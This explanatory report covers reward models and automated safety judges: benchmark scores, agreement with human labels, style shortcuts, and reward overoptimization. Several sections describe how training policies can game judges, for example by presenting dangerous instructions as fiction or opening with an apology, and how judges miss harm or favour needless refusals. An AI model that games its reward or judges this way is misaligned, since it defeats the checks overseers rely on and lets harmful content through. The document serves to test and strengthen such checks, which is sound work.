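Increasing the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters cuts their error rate on RewardBench 2 from 15.6% to 6.0%, with most of the gain coming before 4 billion. The choice of base model can matter as much as size. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama-based model scores seven points higher on RMB than the Qwen3-based one, slightly more than the Qwen3 models gain on that benchmark from the full increase in size.

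The prompted judges Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may be better at judging safety than their scores of 89.5 and 88.1 indicate. Malik and colleagues asked them both to choose the best of four responses and to rate each response from 1 to 10, and reported whichever worked better. The ratings often produced ties, which earned only part of a point. The companies' own filters may also have blocked some of the safety requests.

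### Why small specialised models do well

A small model needs training before it can judge well. Wang and colleagues prompted 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters to act as judges on four parts of RewardBench 2, leaving out safety. The best of three prompting methods averaged 21%, below the 25% that guessing would give. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scored 16% at best, while the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on it averages 62% on the same four parts. Wang and colleagues cut off the judges' answers at 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

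Another proposed use for small models is to have them read a response and guess the instruction behind it. The reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. This raised the average to 34.5%. The method doesn't help with safety, because the right response to a dangerous instruction is to decline it.

Reward models also do better when trained for a single subject. Pan trained a 400-million-parameter encoder on chat, reasoning and safety together, and it scored 79.2% on safety, ten points below the version trained for safety alone. A 150-million-parameter model trained only for safety scored 78.4%, almost as high as the larger model trained on all three.

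The choice of training data affected safety scores more than a ninefold increase in model size did. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of preference pairs. The Allen Institute's Tulu set had 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. An earlier Skywork set had 80,000 pairs, which its makers had picked from existing datasets to produce high benchmark scores. Switching from Tulu to Skywork raised the safety score for all five base models, by 5.2 to 9.1 points, but lowered factual accuracy for all five, by 8.5 to 12.9 points. The Skywork pairs were closer to what the safety part tests, but they weren't better in general.

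It is hard to tell whether a reward model scores well because it judges well or because it was trained on similar examples. Most prompts in RewardBench 2 are new, but the safety prompts come from a dataset that was already public. Skywork AI collected 40 million raw pairs from more than 40 public sources and removed any that shared a run of 13 words or word parts with a benchmark prompt. A later check for shorter overlaps, in responses as well as prompts, found no further contamination. These checks rule out copied questions, but the training data could still include thousands of pairs with the same kinds of request and the same style of refusal, and a developer's own users may write quite differently.

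The leading models are also too similar, which adds to the problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. As scores on that benchmark rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on seven newer tests did not consistently rise.

The Skywork models' success also relied on human labels. In a smaller experiment, Skywork AI started from one reward model and added new pairs filtered in different ways. Filtering by people raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. Giving the language models similar examples that people had already labelled recovered 0.9 points.

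Human labels improved the reward model more when annotators had more support. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved it by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between batches of data. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a guideline for each pair, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. These averages cover all kinds of request, so the effect on safety could be larger or smaller. Skywork AI also couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models of the time as labellers, and today's models might need less help.

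Preference training can leave a model with less usable information about harm. Huo and colleagues froze a range of reward models and trained a simple classifier on each one's internal representations to separate harmful from harmless responses in PKU-SafeRLHF. The classifier was right 90.9% of the time with GPM, an 8-billion-parameter model, but only 54.5% of the time with the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM. An ordinary Llama 2 chat model of the same size as UltraRM scored 78.1%. A 2-billion-parameter reward model also scored 54.5%, which suggests that in both cases the classifier had learned only to give the more common answer.

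### Larger graders and over-refusal

OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards gives a reason to prefer a larger model. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes, the largest about the size of GPT-4 and the smallest trained with roughly 0.001% as much computing power. They measured how accurately each grader judged the individual propositions and how often the combined reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one.

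| Grader | Accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, requests to refuse | Ranking errors, requests to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Even the smallest grader usually put the ideal refusal first, but it made errors in about a third of the comparisons for harmless requests. Consistent with this, when the team trained policies with each grader, safety stayed about level as the grader grew, and over-refusal fell. The style of refusals was good with the smallest grader, got worse with the middle sizes and recovered with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that the smallest grader mainly encouraged refusing, so the policy learned to refuse well but did it too often.

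An accuracy of 43.8% on yes-or-no questions is worse than a coin toss, and the detailed results suggest why. For 14 of the 21 propositions, the accuracies of the two smallest graders add up to within about two points of 100%. On threatening language, for example, they were 2.9% and 97.6%. This would happen if the smallest grader nearly always answered "yes" and the next one nearly always answered "no". In that case, the second grader's 92.5% accuracy on disallowed content would not show that it can recognize such content, because only about 7% of the responses contained any.

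The rankings could still be mostly right because the reward uses the grader's probabilities, not its final answers. A grader that always answers "yes" may assign "yes" a higher probability when the proposition is true, and the fitted weights can use that difference.

These graders had no special training for the task, so a small model trained as a reward model could well do better on harmless requests. RewardBench 2's safety section would not show whether it did, because it tests the refusals that even weak graders ranked well and leaves out the harmless requests where size mattered most. Even on RewardBench, which includes some harmless requests, RAMO's overall safety score rose while its score on those requests fell.

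### What a buyer can infer from a safety score

A low score on RewardBench 2 is a good reason to reject a reward model. The test is easy, and a model that scores 80% still fails to pick out a plain refusal one time in five. A high score shows that the model can recognise a refusal when the alternatives are openly harmful. Differences between models that score above 95% are mostly noise.

High scores on one benchmark don't guarantee high scores on another. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 96.9 on the safety part of RewardBench 2, higher than any model in the table above, but only 59.9 on RMB's harmlessness test, where GPT-4o scored 68.2. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on that test because GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind RMB's labels. Scalar models can still do much better than 59.9, as the newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did with a score of 82.8.

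Teams choosing a reward model should also check how easily good presentation misleads it. INF-ORM's accuracy on RM-Bench is 80% when the two responses match in style, but 54% when the worse response has the better style. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, accuracy falls from 95% to 86.5%. These figures cover chat, maths and code as well as safety, but a policy in training could learn to earn high rewards for dangerous answers by formatting them well.

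The best-scoring reward model may not suit the policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models often trained a policy poorly when the two were built on different base models. The most useful extra test uses the developer's own prompts, with one set of harmful requests and another of harmless requests where the wrong response is a needless refusal. If a full benchmark takes eight minutes to run, this test needs very little computing, and most of the work is writing and labelling the examples. With 200 prompts in each set, a score near 90% on either would have a margin of error of about four points, which is small enough to reveal a model that prefers to refuse.

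## Testing an automated judge against human safety verdicts

Like a reward model, an automated judge needs to be checked on the developer's own responses. In published checks, some judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, while others miss a quarter of the unsafe responses or change their verdict when only the style changes. These results differ partly because the judges differ and partly because researchers chose and labelled the responses differently.

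### Designing the test

The developer samples responses like those the judge will score, and several people label them under the judge's written rules without seeing its verdicts. The developer then compares how well the judge agrees with the labelers with how well they agree with one another, because disagreement among people limits how closely any judge can match them.

Researchers often compare the judge with the annotators' majority vote but compare annotators with one another in pairs, which favours the judge. Suppose three annotators and a judge are each right 84% of the time, independently of one another. Any two annotators agree 73% of the time. The majority vote of all three is right 93% of the time, so the judge agrees with it 79% of the time (0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.07). The judge appears to beat the annotators by six points, although it is only as accurate as each of them. *Designing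 a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns against reading too much into such a gap in its own results. A fairer test leaves out one annotator, then compares both that person and the judge with the majority of the others.

Unsafe responses are usually rare, so a developer may have people label equal numbers of responses that the judge flagged and passed. The developer then has to weight each group by its true size before calculating the false negative rate. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses and passes the other 900. People label 100 from each group and find 95 unsafe responses among the flagged ones and 5 among the passed ones. In this sample, the judge missed 5 of 100 unsafe responses, or 5%. But if 5% of all 900 passed responses are unsafe, it missed 45 of 140, or 32%.

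Some researchers recheck the responses on which the judge and the human labelers disagreed, and correct the human labels. This removes real mistakes, but nobody rechecks the responses on which they agreed, so any mistakes the judge and the labelers share stay in the gold set as correct answers. A person who knows the judge's answer may also defer to it.

Finally, the test needs enough unsafe responses to measure how often the judge misses them. If the true miss rate is 10%, an estimate from only 50 unsafe responses has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

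### Judges that come close to people

Several recent automated judges agree well with human safety verdicts. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash rate both the reasoning and the answer on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe), and averaged the two judges' scores. On 80 examples, kappa between the judges and three human annotators was 0.71 to 0.74, which matched the agreement among the annotators. The comparison covers 1,600 scores, but it is weaker evidence than 1,600 independent scores would be, because the 20 scores for each example concern the same text and most of the principles have little to do with it. For instance, a reply about poison rarely raises intellectual property concerns.

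In three other studies, the automated judge falls slightly short of the human level. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether models understand where cultural norms apply. GPT-5.5 and two annotators sorted 200 responses into appropriate, evasive and harmful. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for subtler problems, such as a chatbot flattering users or presenting itself as a replacement for human company. In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), 18 bilingual annotators checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 3,000 responses in 12 South Asian languages.

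| Judge | What it judged | Kappa with people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Reasoning and answers, on 20 principles | 0.71 to 0.74 | No higher |
| GPT-5.5 | Responses about cultural norms | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Harmful social behaviour | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | Responses in 12 South Asian languages | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o rows probably overstate the judge's performance a little, because in both studies people settled their disagreements before the comparison. GPT-5.5 was better at recognising harmful responses (0.80) than evasive ones (0.62).

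A judge with this level of agreement can still be poorly suited to some questions. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that a prompt received the same safety label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time, and they attribute this to the models' uneven safety training. Some of the inconsistency may come from the judge. If every response were equally safe and the judge had an independent 90% chance of being right in each language, all 12 labels would be correct only 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

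A judge's individual mistakes matter less when it is used to rank models. Huang and colleagues compared 26 models and got nearly the same order when they replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A training reward has to be accurate for individual responses, so a stable ranking is weaker evidence that a judge can provide that reward.

Automated judges and humans agree more closely on simple labels. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a separate benchmark, reports kappas of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi when the judge only had to choose between safe and unsafe. Agreement was lower on its finer scale, so a developer whose reward uses degrees of safety should test the judge on the full scale.

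Judges may also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of models that read images, GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.68 with human annotators, but 0.82 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.83 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper treats the agreement between models as further evidence that GPT-5 is reliable. That agreement could equally mean that the three models share mistakes, or that the human labels contain more random errors than the models' labels. Measuring agreement between people would help distinguish these explanations. If their kappa is about 0.68, noisy labels are a likely cause, but if it is 0.82, the judges are probably missing something that people see.

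Claude Opus 5.5 is the most recent model among these judges. *DailySafe* (2026) used it to assess conversations about everyday situations that included images. People then audited 300 of these conversations and agreed with the judge on safety in 89.7% and on helpfulness in 88.0%. The counts imply that 28 of the 31 conversations with a disputed safety verdict also had a disputed helpfulness verdict, so the errors are concentrated in a small group of difficult conversations. The result is encouraging, but the audit included a second look at disagreements, which makes it less independent than blind labelling. The paper also reports only raw agreement, which can hide a high false negative rate.

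Older and cheaper models can work as judges for simpler tasks. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models with five kinds of judging prompt. Their 534 items covered harmful and illegal behaviour, personal information, brand damage, malicious code and successful jailbreaks, and included two tests of factual or semantic accuracy. GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters, and a few smaller ones such as Qwen2.5 14B matched the human labels closely when given a suitable prompt. The best prompt differed from model to model, so developers who change models should retest the prompt.

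One person supplied all the labels, so the study can't compare the judges' performance with a human's. The items were also roughly balanced between acceptable and unacceptable, unlike the output of a policy that is already fairly safe. The study also had to drop some capable models, OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, because content filters blocked the harmful text they were supposed to judge.

### Missed harm behind a good agreement score

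Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, used GPT-4o mini to rate the harm done by AI counsellors in conversations of up to ten turns. The judge agreed with mental-health experts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement between 64% and 81% of the time, which happens when one verdict is much more common than the other. The paper describes the agreement as strong, which fits the percentages better than the kappas.

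The researchers found these conversations with an automated search that kept revising each one until the judge rated it harmful. This may have made the judge's task harder, because if the judge tends to rate some kind of harmless reply as harmful, the search will turn up many examples of it.

A judge can have a good kappa and still miss many unsafe responses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a system of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 responses in areas such as biology, chemistry and computer security. The system agreed with people on 89.0% of responses and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the safe ones, but it missed 23.6% of the unsafe ones. Those rates imply that about 245 responses were unsafe and that the system missed 58 of them. They also imply a kappa of about 0.76, higher than that of any judge in the table above.

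The system missed 33% of unsafe responses in biology and 11% in computer security. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would underestimate the risk in biology. For two of the models tested, the system had flagged half of the sampled responses and passed the other half. Unless the published rate corrects for this, the system could miss a larger share of unsafe responses in ordinary use.

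Small general-purpose judges can fail more completely. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges label the same responses to 900 altered versions of harmful requests as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. On one set of responses, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78% of the time without labelling any response as compliance. The reference judge found 128 compliant responses and Claude Opus 5 found 179. The small judge could still reach 78% agreement because most of the responses were refusals, which are easy to recognise.

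Human labels support the larger judges. Volunteers who did not know the study's hypotheses labelled a sample from the same set. Their labels, weighted to represent all 900 responses, gave a compliance rate of 28%, with a wide margin of error (19% to 41%). On the same sample, the rate was 23% with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, 15% with the reference judge and zero with the small Llama model.

The small judges mostly mislabelled compliance as evasion, especially when a dangerous answer looked like fiction. In another set, the reference judge identified 26 such answers. Two of the small judges identified none of them, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b identified all 26. The instructions told judges to assess the substance of a response, but also mentioned fiction in the definition of evasion. Bin Safi suggests that the small judges matched responses to this surface cue.

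Size isn't the whole explanation, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The judges had to answer in one word, but the models that write out their reasoning first avoided the problem. Small models trained specifically for safety judging may avoid it too, but the study did not test them.

A developer can catch this kind of failure without human labels by counting how often the judge uses each label. If a judge labels 180 responses as evasions and none as compliance, somebody should read those responses to check whether any of them complied.

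### Disagreements about the rule

Judges sometimes disagree because they use different definitions of safety. The six judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* assessed two groups of responses. The first group gave advice in regulated areas such as finance or dealt with automated decisions about people, while the second concerned more obvious harms, including violence and crime.

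Unlike the other five models, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice responses as unsafe. Its stated reason was that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, a coherent position that some developers would share. The study had no human labels, which would have resolved the disagreement only if the annotators had a rule about who may give financial advice.

The researchers also translated each response into five languages to see whether a judge would repeat its verdict. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected score interpreted much like kappa. The figures below are for whether the response was safe.

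| Judge | Alpha, advice and decisions | Alpha, obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Command A | 0.09 | 0.37 |

GPT-4o mini has no score for advice because it gave every response the same verdict. Command A scored only 0.09, even though its verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, because it called nearly all the responses safe and the few exceptions changed with the language. These disagreements were rare, but they involved the cases a developer needs the judge for.

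More precise instructions help, but the developer still has to decide what to put in them. When someone asks how to steal card details, a model may explain how to protect them instead. Bin Safi had to decide whether this counts as a refusal or an evasion. Calling it an evasion raised the share of responses that Claude Opus 5 did not count as refusals by 8.9 percentage points, although the responses were the same. Together with two later changes to the labels, this decision raised that share by 16.3 points, while the share of compliant responses only rose from 21.8% to 22.0%. The developer's choice of rule can therefore change the over-refusal rate substantially while barely affecting the rate of dangerous answers.

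### Keeping the content and changing the style

A judge can agree with human verdicts by relying on a feature that only correlates with safety. For example, a test set might contain 50 safe responses and 50 unsafe ones, with 45 of the safe responses and 5 of the unsafe ones opening with an apology. A judge that only checks for an apology would be right on 90 of the 100 responses and have a kappa of 0.80, higher than most of the real judges described above. A policy trained on its verdicts could get the highest score by apologising and then giving dangerous instructions.

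To expose such shortcuts, researchers change the style of a response while keeping its content fixed. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 safe and 50 unsafe responses as bullet points, as news or as a story. New human labels matched the original ones on at least 99% of the rewritten responses, so the rewriting hardly changed people's safety verdicts. The story format had a large effect on the automated judges' verdicts, while bullet points had little.

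| Judge | Unsafe responses missed, original | Missed, as a story | Safe responses flagged, original | Flagged, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

A story made the first three judges more likely to call a response safe, whether or not the response was dangerous. Accuracy doesn't show the full effect because the judges missed more unsafe responses but wrongly flagged fewer safe ones, and these changes partly offset each other. WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, while the number of unsafe responses it missed rose from one to six. A story made Llama Guard 3 slightly less likely to call a response safe.

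The test included only 50 unsafe responses, so the largest rise, from 12% to 36%, represents 12 responses, and Llama Guard's two-point change represents one. All four judges are also specialised classifiers from 2024, but Bin Safi's small general-purpose judges failed in a similar way, which suggests that stories can mislead other kinds of judge too.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024 as judges that pick the safer of two responses. They used 2,303 pairs of responses, each labelled by three people. In one test, each judge compared a response with a copy that began with an apology and a stated refusal but then gave the same content, so the right answer was a tie.

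GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by as much as 98 points (the share of comparisons the copy won minus the share it lost), and GPT-4o preferred it by 83 points. Command R preferred the original by 49 points, while Command R Plus was almost neutral.

The 98% figure comes from a very artificial comparison in which the two responses had identical content, so the judge could react only to the apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's second test is closer to ordinary use. It compared responses from two different models, added the apology to every response from one of them, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. The largest change was 15 points, again for GPT-4 Turbo. The order of the two responses had a larger effect, shifting the win rate by up to 29 points. A developer can correct for order by running each comparison both ways, but has no equally simple way to correct for an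 apology.

A 15-point change is still enough to reverse many comparisons between models. The judges that agreed most with human labels were not consistently the most robust, and larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. GPT-4o, one of the best judges in Biskupski and Kleber's study, changed its win rate by 13 points in response to an apology.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant improved both robustness and agreement with people by combining several judges into a jury, particularly when they considered each judge's biases in choosing members. A judge biased towards apologies can partly offset one biased against them. Even the best jury was still somewhat sensitive to features such as apologies.

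The published agreement figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from responses in their original style, so they don't show whether newer judges have the same weakness. A developer can repeat the test with little effort by restyling the gold set, having people confirm that the labels still hold, and running the judge again.

### What "A Coin Flip for Safety" measured

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the harshest assessment of automated judges. The researchers gave altered versions of 100 harmful requests to four open models and obtained 6,642 human labels for the responses. They tested four judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful and half harmless. Accuracy was mostly between 50% and 60%, barely above chance.

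People rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. When the researchers rechecked 90 ratings, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful, so poor labelling is unlikely to explain the result.

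The choice of responses explains more, because people labelled only those that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. They considered 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%, so the other 78% were false alarms by StrongREJECT. (The paper swaps the two percentages, printing 78% as the harmful share.)

Such a set is difficult for any judge that makes similar mistakes. For example, a judge might review 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful. If it catches 90 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 45 harmless ones, it is right 94.5% of the time. A test set drawn only from the flagged responses could contain 45 harmful and 45 harmless ones. A second judge with the same errors would mark all 90 as harmful and score 50%, despite being right on 94.5% of the full set.

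A judge can therefore be about 50% accurate on these responses and still have good accuracy on ordinary ones. The study also can't provide an overall false negative rate, because it has no labels for responses that StrongREJECT classified as safe.

The four judges were Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3, all older models built for safety classification. The researchers left out proprietary models, partly because providers often suspended accounts that submitted harmful text for judging. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to a frontier model prompted with a detailed rubric.

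Researchers who test a model's defences often try many altered prompts and count a success as soon as a judge flags one response. The more attempts they make, the more likely the flagged response is to be a false alarm. Safety training similarly pushes a model towards responses that the judge wrongly passes.

Having the four judges vote did little to solve the problem. On some kinds of request, they were almost unanimous but wrong. One judge with an overall accuracy of 54% was right on only 17% of the responses that the other three had all misjudged. Voting corrects mistakes only when the judges make different ones, so these shared mistakes limit how much it can help.

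### Judges that follow different rubrics

One response to these failures is to train judges to apply whatever rules they receive. Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) argue in *Reliable to Expressive* that a judge trained on one fixed rubric learns shortcuts, such as treating polite wording or a stock apology as a sign of safety. They instead trained a 12-billion-parameter judge on many different rubrics.

They gave GPT-4.1 a prompt, a response and the human label, and asked it to write a rubric that would justify that label. They then had a separate judge apply each rubric to the same response, and discarded any rubric that led to a verdict different from the human label. This left about 27,000 examples, which they added to 28,000 with a fixed rubric.

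The researchers trained the judge with only the fixed rubric for two passes through the data, then increased the share of varied rubrics until it reached 80%. They tested it on 520 human-labelled responses about financial wrongdoing, such as fraud and money laundering, using three rubrics. The judge assessed whether each response carried out a harmful behaviour under the first rubric, whether it broke a stated policy under the second, and whether it would help someone commit financial wrongdoing under the third.

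| Judge | Harmful behaviour | Policy violation | Help with financial wrongdoing | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 75.0% | 59.6% | 84.2% | 24.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion, before training | 91.4% | 85.2% | 86.0% | 6.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.0% | 92.2% | 92.3% | 1.4 |
| New judge, fixed rubric only | 93.2% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 1.4 |
| New judge, all rubrics mixed from the start | 92.8% | 89.8% | 89.2% | 3.6 |
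| New judge, varied rubrics added gradually | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 0.8 |

The final judge held 94% to 95% accuracy across the three rubrics and caught 93% to 96% of the unsafe responses. Mixing all the rubrics from the start gave a less stable judge than using one fixed rubric. The advantage of the gradual method is small, since the difference between a gap of 1.4 points and one of 0.8 is about three or four responses out of 520. Most of the improvement over the original Gemma model came from ordinary training with the fixed rubric.

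The good results on finance are compatible with the inconsistent verdicts on financial advice. Almost any rule would forbid helping someone launder money, but whether an investment tip is safe depends on what the developer permits.

Lim and colleagues changed the rubric but not the responses, so their experiment doesn't test whether a story or an apology would still mislead the judge. The evidence that the judge followed the rubric is also incomplete, because the correct labels were the same under all three rubrics. A judge that ignored the rubric and relied on accurate prior knowledge of financial crime would have scored just as well.

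A judge that follows a written policy should respond to changes in the policy's meaning but not to changes in wording alone. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models that judge AI agents, and they reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites of a policy as to real changes in what it allowed. All four were small and inexpensive, so a frontier model might well do better.

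A developer can run two tests on a gold set. In the first, the developer rewords a rule without changing its meaning and counts the verdicts that change, which should be very few. In the second, the developer changes the rule so that the correct label for some responses flips, for example by allowing general investment advice that the old rule prohibited, and counts how many of the judge's verdicts on those responses also flip. A judge that passes only the first test may be applying a fixed standard of safety, in which case it would keep enforcing the old rule after the change.

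## Training on the reward and checking the resulting model

A judge can agree well with people on a gold set and still lead to a bad policy, because the gold set contains only responses from before training. Training searches for new responses that score highly, and it can find ones that the judge overrates.

Even very rare errors in a reward model can matter. Suppose one in 1,000 of the policy's responses uses a trick, such as presenting dangerous instructions as a story, that earns one point more than any other response. A test of 450 responses has a 64% chance of missing the trick. But the best solution to the training objective weights each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, so a one-point lead multiplies the odds of the trick by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If all the other responses score the same, the trick then appears in 96% of responses.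 Real training usually stops well short of this solution, but it moves in that direction.

### Rising reward, falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward over-optimisation develops. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

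The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β (unrelated to the KL penalty's β) sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, quality peaks at a *d* of 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses, and returns to its starting level at a *d* of 5. For reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ fitted better. The team worked out the best-of-*n* formula from samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

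The fall in quality suggests that the policy has found systematic errors in the proxy, because random errors would only slow the rise in quality. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent noise of the same size, each extra point of reward would still bring half a point of quality on average.

Larger proxy reward models and more labels both led to higher gold scores. The KL penalty had much the same effect as ending training sooner and did not raise the gold-score curve, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

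Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

More labels let a policy move further before quality suffers, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on how much quality a policy can gain from *M* comparisons while staying within a KL divergence of *K*:

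$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

σ is the spread in quality among possible responses, and *p* is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning resembles picking the tallest person from a crowd. The best of *N* random draws from a bell curve beats the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, and *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* responses. With *p* at 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit by only 11%.

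Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Under the formula, a developer who collects ten times as many cheap AI labels can justify adding only about 2.3 to the KL budget. The proof assumes that labels are either correct or wrong at random, so it doesn't cover a labelling model that always misses the same kind of harm.

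### What a benchmark score predicts

In most projects nobody knows α, β or the true quality of a response, so the developer has to rely on a benchmark score alone. Malik and colleagues tested what scores on their own benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict about a reward model's later use.

A reward model's benchmark score strongly predicts how well it picks the best of several responses. In one test, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven sets of tasks, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87.

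The team then used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the policy's own lineage, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but with poor benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
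| Policy's own lineage, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

A very low benchmark score was a useful warning, but above about 50, higher scores brought no further gain. The reward model that scored 72.9 left the policy performing about as it had before training. Without the three low scorers, the correlation between benchmark score and the trained policy's average, calculated from the published results, is −0.72. Choosing the top scorer would therefore have been a mistake here, but the correlation depends heavily on which reward models the team included, so it doesn't show that better scores generally do harm.

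Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, the mismatched pair in the last row, share a base model and differ only in their later training, so they are also more closely related than "a different model family" suggests. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

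Best-of-16 sampling probably agrees with the benchmark because it is a mild form of optimisation that only chooses among responses the policy already writes. In the invented example above, best-of-16 sampling reaches a *d* of about 1.35, well before the peak. Reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes, so the reward model scores responses increasingly unlike those in the benchmark.

The seven best-of-16 tasks cover maths, coding, factual questions, reasoning and following instructions, and none of them measures safety. The paper gives only the average score for the nine tests after reinforcement learning, with no separate safety score. The experiment is good evidence that benchmark scores can mislead, but a developer can't use it to estimate how many unsafe answers or needless refusals a given reward model will lead to.

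### Judges that match on a test and diverge in training

Automated judges that write out their reasons can also perform similarly on benchmarks but produce very different policies. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, with RRM-32B, one trained specifically to judge. The two were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, and the team used each to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

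The judges differed in their reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and one response is better because it is kind. A judge can correctly pick that response but cite its bullet points as the reason, and a policy trained on that verdict may learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of responses and check whether the judge's reasons matched it.

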